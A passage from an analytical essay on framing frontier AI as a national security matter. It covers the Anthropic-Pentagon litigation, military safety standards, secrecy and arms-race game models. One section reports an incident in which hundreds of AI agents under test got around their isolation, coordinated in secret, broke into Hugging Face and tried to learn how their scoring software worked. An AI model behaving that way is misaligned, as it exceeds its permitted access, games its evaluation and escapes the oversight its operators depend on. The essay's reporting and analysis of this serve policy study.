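The term "military control" is also debatable. Hegseth and Michael are civilian appointees, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The government's supporters say that elected leaders ought to have this power. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic's restrictions were a private company's rules, which voters never approved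 and which the company could neither enforce technically nor monitor. Its weakness is its reliance on the word "lawful". If surveillance law lags behind the technology, as Amodei claimed, removing the company's limit leaves nothing in its place until Congress acts.

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the emergency route remains untested. The California court observed that the threat contradicted the designation, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Even an unused threat could persuade a more timid company to give way. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. If every supplier accepts the clause, the military will have set the terms for defence work without compelling anyone. The court record contains no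 evidence that companies have loosened their terms for civilian users to match, which would be needed to show that the military had set those terms too.

### Weaker safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China and of existential danger has let AI companies bring weaker safety standards into military systems.

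Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr distinguished measuring how dangerous a technology is, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much danger to accept, which society does through its political institutions. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers turn such limits into permitted failure rates. Safety Integrity Level 2, a common grade, requires a protective function to fail no more than once in every 100 times it is needed, and Level 4, the strictest, no more than once in 10,000. The builder then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its limit in the specific setting where it will be used.

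Suppose an army wants software to warn when its own troops are inside a target area. If the software must meet Level 2 and the army expects to rely on it 1,000 times, the software can miss at most ten warnings. The army cannot tell from a model's score on general reasoning puzzles whether the model will miss ten or 200.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use established safety terms without the discipline that used to come with them. Companies now use "safety case" for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or specifying a use. A military buyer who hears familiar terms may assume that the usual checks have been done, and the supposed race with China gives the buyer a reason not to ask.

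As evidence, they cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. It tested general capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and ended with the creation of an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

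This shows that the vocabulary has changed and that the Pentagon wanted to move quickly, but it includes no example of a military system that officials approved under the new approach and would have rejected under the old one. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that details of the new testing methods are scarce, and classification could be hiding failures as well as successes. Rathbun's warning can support either side of the argument, because it came from inside the military and asked for more caution.

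The paper's argument about existential risk is its weakest. It quotes Vice President JD Vance saying that the AI future will not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and suggests that the companies' vague use of "safety" made it easier to dismiss. That may be true, but Vance was dismissing safety worries, not using them to justify haste, and a politician eager to build might have been just as impatient with Starr. The paper also credits the United States with setting strict limits for nuclear systems in the middle of the Cold War, which is evidence against any simple link between rivalry and low standards. It attributes the difference to who sets the limit. Its remarks on how badly the models perform date from April 2025 and are now dated, but its demand for a stated failure rate still holds, since even a much better model needs one for each job.

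If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, though, control is moving from military engineers to companies, the opposite of what the securitization objection predicts. In the Anthropic dispute, by contrast, the company said its model was not dependable enough to kill without supervision, and the department wanted the restriction on that use removed. According to the California court, the department and outside cloud providers test each version of Claude before the military uses it, but the court did not say what failure rate they accept. Public evidence therefore cannot settle whether standards have fallen.

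### Which dangers count

"AI security" can mean stopping a foreign state from stealing a company's models. It can also mean making the models themselves hard to manipulate, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that a model will read. Some cybersecurity specialists fear that treating AI as a national security issue favours the first meaning, because thieves and foreign agents fit the idea of an enemy, while a system that makes mistakes does not. The two problems need different remedies, since better guards and passwords at a laboratory would not stop a hospital's AI assistant from obeying instructions in a stranger's email.

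Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a military that builds on commercial models inherits their weaknesses. An adversary who tampers with a model's training data or parameters may reach the weapons system that uses it. Treating safety as secondary to security could therefore make the military itself less secure.

The Anthropic litigation partly contradicts the idea that security officials ignore unreliability, because AI's unpredictability helped the government win. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

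The unpredictability that counted against Anthropic, however, was the risk that Claude would refuse a request. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and accepted the department's concern that people could die if it refused during an operation. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei's concern, that people could die if Claude did as it was told and got the target wrong, did not count against the company. The government also conceded to the California court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If officials had mainly feared unreliable software, they would have had the same complaint against every company they bought from. In their account, Anthropic differed from the others because they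 did not trust it.

One lawsuit cannot show that a whole government has narrowed its attention. Better evidence would be a fall in spending on reliability testing as spending on protection against theft rose, or rules that require companies to report stolen models but not malfunctions.

The litigation also shows how little control people have over the way others use their warnings. Anthropic had published statements about the threats that frontier models pose to make the case for restraint. In November an America First think tank cited those statements in support of the Pentagon when it asked the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

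### What civilian bodies still control

Civilians still handle much of American AI policy. The General Services Administration negotiated the August 2025 agreement that offered Claude to all three branches of government. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and its executives discussed the model with the White House. The California court cites news reports that the president's budget office began writing rules for agencies' use of it, and that early users included NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department.

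The objection has even less support in diplomacy. The Treasury leads the American side in AI talks with China, although Trump has put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Nobody knows who would speak for a government about AI in the P5 process, or whether a civilian regulator could contradict a defence official there.

Critics can reply that civilian control may serve military ends, as it did after 1946, when a civilian commission took over atomic energy from the US Army and kept making bombs. The events of February partly fit this pattern. Civilian agencies dropped Claude on a civilian president's order, but they were enforcing the outcome of a dispute over weapons and surveillance. The General Services Administration announced that it stood with the president in rejecting attempts to "politicize" national security work.

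Whether a civilian body can say no is a more useful test of military control than who wears a uniform. The California court found that some of the agencies Anthropic sued had taken no relevant action or only interim steps, so compliance was not universal, but its account does not show any agency openly refusing. A judge, rather than an agency, stopped the wider ban. As of late November 2026, her injunction still protected civilian agencies' use of Claude, and the surviving designation applied only to the defence department's own supply chain.

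## Does a security frame increase secrecy, and does that matter?

The objection's second empirical claim is that governments hide more once they treat frontier AI as a security matter. AI companies already protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They also withhold test results and news of accidents, and conceal how far ahead they are.

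### What companies would hide anyway

Any company would guard its weights, since a thief who copied them would get a very expensive product for nothing. But commercial motives alone have not produced enough protection to stop a foreign intelligence service. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has a security scale that runs from SL1 to SL5, and only the top two levels protect against a determined state. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that as of September 2024 no AI company had reached SL3, the level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

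Belfield thinks companies would need help from intelligence agencies to reach those levels, and would be unlikely to try unless governments made their competitors do the same. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, let officials examine their finances and sex lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. He expects such rules to drive researchers away and slow the work down, though people who fear a race might welcome that delay.

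A security frame would probably lead to better protection of model weights, which is mostly a good thing. But the same rules also control people. A researcher who needs a clearance to enter her office has reason to keep quiet about a failed safety test, even if a thief could learn nothing about the weights from the result.

Companies have their own reasons to hide bad test results and accidents, which can bring lawsuits and lose customers. They also have reasons to publish, and outside researchers can test any model that is on sale. A security frame seems most likely to add secrecy through classification, which takes the choice to publish away from the company and can make disclosure a crime, as American law did with atomic research after the Second World War.

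Companies also conceal a lead partly for commercial reasons, since they develop models privately before releasing them. States have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a weakness or avoiding a hostile response. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence, because it would be so large, but they also expect a race to push development into secrecy and deprive the public of a say. Both could be true, since a rival's spies might find a data centre whose purpose the country's own voters never learn. Racing itself probably promotes secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so some of the increase might happen whatever frame governments used.

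It also matters whom a government is hiding things from. Nuclear diplomats publish little, but they meet to share information with each other. A strategic stability dialogue could leave the public knowing less about AI while rival governments learn more.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Belfield's case against secrecy relies on two American scares of the 1950s. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the Soviet Union actually had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. Design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States.

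The missile gap came next. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred missiles perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands during the 1960s. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off, the kind of first-strike advantage that undermines strategic stability. In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40.

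Soviet secrecy helped cause the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Moscow hid its real numbers while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American secrecy then helped preserve the belief. Officials sidelined dissenters in the Army and Navy and classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in those years, later wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing", because the secret reports they let him read were wrong.

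Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) applies the lesson to AI. Software is probably harder to verify than missiles. A state could fake an advance fairly easily, and its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match it. Belfield and Ruhl thought the talk in Washington of an "AI gap" with China was exaggerated, because America and its allies dominated chips, talent and leading research. Their evidence is now four years old. Unlike with missiles in the 1950s, a foreign government can buy access to many American models and test them, so the danger of a false gap is greatest for unreleased models.

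The history shows that secret estimates are hard to correct, but it is weaker evidence of what openness would have achieved. The United States did not slow its missile programme when it learned there was no missile gap, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. The way it revealed this knowledge may also have done harm. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear to Moscow in a speech that Washington knew there was no gap. Belfield reports that Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and he describes the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as a response. They can hardly have prepared that test in nine days, though the speech may have hardened their attitude.

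Belfield also cites the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which Moscow expanded in the 1970s partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating on the treaty banning such weapons. But Richard Nixon had publicly announced the end of the American programme in 1969, and he did end it. The announcement alone gave Soviet officials no reason to believe him.

When a reader pointed out that intelligence agencies also underestimate their rivals, Belfield agreed that his essay did not establish an overall pattern and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. In one of his own counterexamples, the United States forecast that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

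In 2024 Belfield suggested several safeguards for a secret AI project, including protection for whistleblowers, oversight by Congress and the courts, and a culture of internal debate "like 1950s RAND". RAND is an odd model, because his earlier essay describes an institute where a colleague bluntly told the young Ellsberg at his first meeting that he was "absolutely wrong", yet the analysts were still obsessed with a missile gap that did not exist. Candid argument is of limited use if everyone relies on the same mistaken estimates. Outside oversight seems more promising because it brings in people who did not write them.

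### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can race harder when they know more about each other, although the missile gap suggests the opposite. In its mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and the team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

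A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) are racing, and the maximum capability is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2.

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. A wins by 0.6 to 0.2, and there is no disaster.
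- If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% chance of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, B drops every precaution, because it has nothing to lose, and scores 1.2. A has to cut its safety to 0.4 to hold its place, so the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

Now suppose B's capability is only 0.4. If both teams know this, A can win with complete safety, and the risk falls to zero. If A knows only its own capability, it still cuts its safety to 0.8, and the risk stays at 20%. Openness makes this race safer because the capability gap is wide, whereas it made the earlier race more dangerous because the gap was narrow.

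Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A high *µ* means that capability matters more than cutting corners. Secrecy between the teams helps in the top two rows and does harm in the bottom row.

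The safest column, where teams don't know even their own capabilities, is probably out of reach. Armstrong and his colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively in that position in 2013, but companies now test their models constantly. A government that classifies its work can only move from the last column, where capabilities are public, to the one before it, where each team knows only its own. For the bitter enemies in the top row, that lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. Halving their enmity while leaving capabilities public would lower it to 23%.

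This matters for the objection because a security frame may increase enmity and secrecy together. If it raised enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 and hid each side's capability, the risk in the first two rows would rise from 23% to 33%, even though secrecy alone lowers the risk there. The inputs are invented, so only the comparison is informative. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust if they need to reach an agreement.

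### When luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but replaces the teams with two states and gives the weaker one some chance of winning. A state's probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and if *m* is 20, the same lead gives 88%.

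They found that it is never safer for states to know their own capabilities than to know nothing. Whether it is safer for them to know each other's capabilities depends on decisiveness (*m*). In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness was safer when *m* was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. As *m* approaches 0, neither state gains anything by cutting corners, so both choose complete safety whatever they know.

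Two states that know they are closely matched will cut corners on safety only if a small advantage is likely to win the race. As luck becomes more important, they quickly return to caution. A weak state that knows only its own position is slower to become cautious, and the larger role of luck also gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

Races tend to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and they were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb and spend accordingly. If frontier AI improves reliably with more computing power, as Belfield assumes, the race may already be fairly decisive. That would count against the securitization critics,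 because Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy can help under that condition.

They also warn that exaggerated claims about rapid progress could persuade states that a race is more decisive than it is. Each side would then cut corners for an advantage that depends mostly on luck.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use point both ways on whether secrecy does harm. In the missile race, hidden information did harm when the gap between the two sides was wide. But the public success of Sputnik prompted Washington to speed up its own satellite project, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

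In both models each side chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to the other. That leaves out the main reason for strategic stability talks, which is that each side may restrain itself as long as it can see the other doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can hold each other to a safe pace, though this is harder if each can hide its latest systems until it deploys them.

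For instance, suppose safety research advances at half of a firm's top speed and both firms keep pace with it. If one secretly races for three months before the other can respond, it gains a lead worth six weeks of full-speed work. If it can hide for a year, the lead is worth six months, so cheating is more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

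The value of secrecy therefore depends partly on whether an agreement is possible. Closely matched enemies with no prospect of an agreement may be safer if they cannot see each other's progress, but enemies who want mutual restraint need to see enough to detect cheating. Putting AI on the agenda makes sense only if governments think mutual restraint is achievable, and they would undermine it by classifying everything the other side needs to check.

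### What the world learned about the Hugging Face attack

An accident in July 2026 is the best recent test of what classification might hide. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while being tested on their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

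On 26 August OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

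Neither race model in its basic form fits this accident very well, because the agents did their damage during a test, and in both models only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. In that version, both states take fewer precautions, because part of the benefit of one state's caution goes to its rival.

If the same test had taken place in a classified programme, Hugging Face could still have noticed the attack and told the public, but secrecy would have hidden who was responsible. Other governments would have known that a large, coordinated intrusion had occurred, and would have had to guess whether the cause was a criminal gang, a foreign state or an accident. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect an American government operation.

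A classified regime would probably also have withheld METR's findings. Any laboratory that tests agents, in any country, would want to know that hundreds of them had found a way around their isolation and worked together. Some details, such as how the agents broke in, could help real attackers, so a government could reasonably withhold them. It would have much less reason to hide that the isolation failed, but officials who classify a whole incident do not have to make that distinction.

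An alert channel, like the one Washington and Beijing announced in September, could carry the most urgent facts without revealing a model's weights or the full extent of its abilities. On 20 July, a message might have said that a company's test had caused the intrusion and that the government had not ordered it, and explained whether the agents were still active and how others could recognise them in their own systems. Belfield similarly proposes that an American-led AI project could reassure a rival by giving it redacted test results.

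Washington could have sent no more than a suspicion through the channel until OpenAI identified its agents, nine days after the attack began. The receiving government would also have to believe the message, and a state that had launched a cyberattack itself might blame runaway agents. OpenAI's account was easier to believe because METR and Redwood had investigated too. A classified programme could send the same alert, but the alert would be as credible only if the programme let in outsiders whom the other side trusted.

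## Does a security frame make states race faster?

The race models treat the enmity between rivals as a given. The objection's third empirical claim is that governments and companies partly create it. Once officials present frontier AI as a matter of national survival, critics argue, their own country and its rival both develop it faster and take fewer precautions. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Officials or companies name a rival state as the threat.
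2. They describe falling behind that rival as a danger to the nation's survival, which is much worse than losing trade or prestige.
3. Safety rules cost time, so they come to look like weakness.
4. The rival notices and responds in kind, which seems to prove that the first warnings were right.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much depends on the claim about survival. In it, American officials think building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so they build it because holding back looks twice as dangerous.

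Now suppose the officials consider Chinese dominance only a quarter as bad as losing control, and think China would run the same 10% risk of losing control itself. Holding back is then as bad as a 6.5% chance of disaster, so they wait, even though the technology and the odds are the same as before.

### The claim since 2018

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh stated the worry early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race, and feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. But they observed that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China were announcing plans to lead the world. Their abstract thus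 already contains the later dispute over whether talk of a race causes competition or reflects it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of falling behind in AI to China's 2017 plan to lead the field by 2030, and describes how companies used those fears. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that if they restricted facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 the head of Scale AI, a defence contractor, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

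The Transformer article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the paper is not independent support for his view, which has hardened since 2018. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the idea of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He writes that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

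Chinese policy documents give him some support. According to Transformer, the government's main AI strategy, called AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power into a single effort, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) similarly concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

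If this is right, it counts against the last step of the mechanism. American companies and officials have talked about a race for nine years, and China has not clearly joined it. Supporters of the objection can answer that China is responding slowly, or that it would not publish its response. They also have some testimony for a weaker version of the claim. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one second-hand remark, but it suggests that race talk could do harm by weakening a rival's cautious faction, even if the rival's official strategy does not change.

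### When safety rules look like weakness

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, focuses on safety rules. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by removing dangers. His US examples are Trump's revocation of Joe Biden's executive order on AI and Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style regulation.

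His evidence about companies comes from early 2025, when the White House asked the public for advice on the AI Action Plan:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
- Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle, and wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.
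- Anthropic supported strengthening American dominance and urged the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. It also warned that a shortage of energy could drive developers abroad.
- Amazon linked national security to "technological dynamism and open markets".

The government received 10,068 submissions, according to the Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, so these four are weak evidence of what most respondents wanted. They still matter because three of the four companies build leading frontier models and all of them have money to lobby. But they cannot show that companies persuaded the government to adopt the frame, because Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase Google's submission quoted.

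Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that the company used China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Like Futerman's word counts, this count has no baseline. The copyright proposal is more telling, because OpenAI would very likely have wanted to avoid paying for training data even if China had no AI companies.

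The submissions do not all point towards fewer safeguards, though. Anthropic also used the same national security argument to ask for oversight, in the form of federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and tries to show that deregulation fails even on those terms. He argues that deregulation makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and speed makes a country safer overall, and he disputes all three. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks good rules can help an industry, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He also argues that deregulation makes it easier for anyone to use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and leaves governments less able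 to control AGI.

His last reply is the most persuasive, because removing a rule exposes a country to its own criminals and accidents whatever China does. The others are weaker. His figures on the gap date from early 2025, and one period of convergence does not show that leads never last. Critics writing in Lawfare go further and claim that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, who copy the leader's discoveries. But if leads are short, companies have more reason to cut corners, because in the race models closely matched enemies who can see each other's capabilities take the greatest risks. Deregulation could therefore be very tempting even if it is futile. The comparison with cars also proves little, because the AI market moves much faster and a safety test might delay a release by months.

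Abiri finds a comparable pattern in China, though with less evidence because Beijing does not publish its internal debates. The generative AI rules it issued in July 2023 dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept strict content controls, compulsory security assessments and a register of algorithms.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a computer analysis of how words cluster in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, describes Chinese security goals for AI as tied to social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance. Beijing's fear of disorder at home gives it a security reason to write more rules for AI, while its fear of a foreign lead gives it a security reason to write fewer.

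Biden's officials were also preoccupied with beating China, according to reporters who spoke to them, but they kept an executive order that placed safety requirements on AI developers. Trump's officials cited the same race as a reason to revoke it. So an administration can fear falling behind a named rival without deciding that safety requirements are a weakness. Companies have also used competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic has cited it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has cited it to argue against them.

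### Why the argument for racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against the race within the security frame, accepting two assumptions made by the race's supporters. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which must include the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race threatens the winner's survival in three ways.

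One danger of an American race to superintelligence is war. A rival that believed superintelligence would give a decisive advantage would regard the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Washington could avoid this danger if the rival had not noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be nobody to race. It could also avoid it by hiding the project, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely. A rival that expected to win might not attack either, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse. If spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

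The next danger is loss of control. A state gains a sudden, decisive advantage only if AI improves extremely fast, because its rivals would keep up with gradual progress. Very fast improvement also leaves researchers the least time to work out how to control the system. Losing control would also do the most harm in this case, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the state that owns it.

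Finally, the small group controlling such a system would have as decisive an advantage over the rest of its own country as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think a US victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect, especially if officials had built the system quickly and in secret.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning alone but will race if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

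| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So on these numbers the state should hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, which requires very little trust.

A security frame can change the result by changing either trust or the payoffs. Naming the rival as an enemy lowers *p*, the state's confidence that its rival will hold back. Describing defeat as the end of the nation lowers the 0 in the top row, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. If that payoff fell to −10, holding back would be worth 20*p* − 10, and the state would need to be at least 58% confident that its rival would hold back. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the state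 would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust would be enough.

Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who thinks an early treaty would collapse, is about the 2 in the bottom row. He would give winning alone a much higher value, because he expects a comfortable lead to leave time for safety. Katzke and Futerman set it low because of the three dangers. Anyone who doubts that a rival would attack and believes that superintelligence will be easy to control has little reason to accept so low a value.

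There are reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and they point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. The danger of war early in a race is therefore probably smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest, but the other two dangers they describe do not depend on it.

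Their argument also applies only to a project to build superintelligence, and they accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without one. They think such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would help inspectors verify a ban. The two will be harder to tell apart if companies approach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they already sell.

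Their paper partly supports the securitization objection and partly undercuts it. They argue for restraint solely on grounds of national survival, without asking any state to put humanity first. A security frame would slow the race if officials accepted all of this reasoning, but it speeds the race up when they believe in the prize and discount the dangers, as a government that wants to win and regards safety rules as a burden roughly does.

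### How people respond to race messages

Experiments have tested parts of the mechanism on the public. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American attitudes, included one on arms-race messages. Every participant first read that leading analysts believe an AI arms race between the United States and China is beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

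- The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- The article on risk quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- The article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All the participants then rated two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if it had to give up some advantages.

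The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article and Hawking's appeal to humanity had little effect. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

The experiment could not measure the effect of the race frame itself, because even the participants who read no article had already heard that a race was beginning. It measured only what an argument adds to that frame, so its apparent evidence against the claim that nationalist messages create an appetite for racing is limited. Some of the gap between the Musk and Hawking articles may also reflect what people thought of the two men.

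The results are still relevant to nuclear diplomacy, where officials are more likely to warn about the risks of an arms race than to urge their own side to win one. The only message that reduced support for military AI was a warning about those risks. The results give less support to Futerman's hope of replacing the national frame with one about humanity.

A rival's behaviour seems to affect people more than arguments do. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when the question supposed that another country was building such weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The headline names China, but the question specified only another country. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a contrary result from a much smaller experiment,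 with only 42 participants, all from one online channel. People who first imagined an American president learning of a Chinese AI breakthrough gave somewhat higher odds of cooperation between the two countries.

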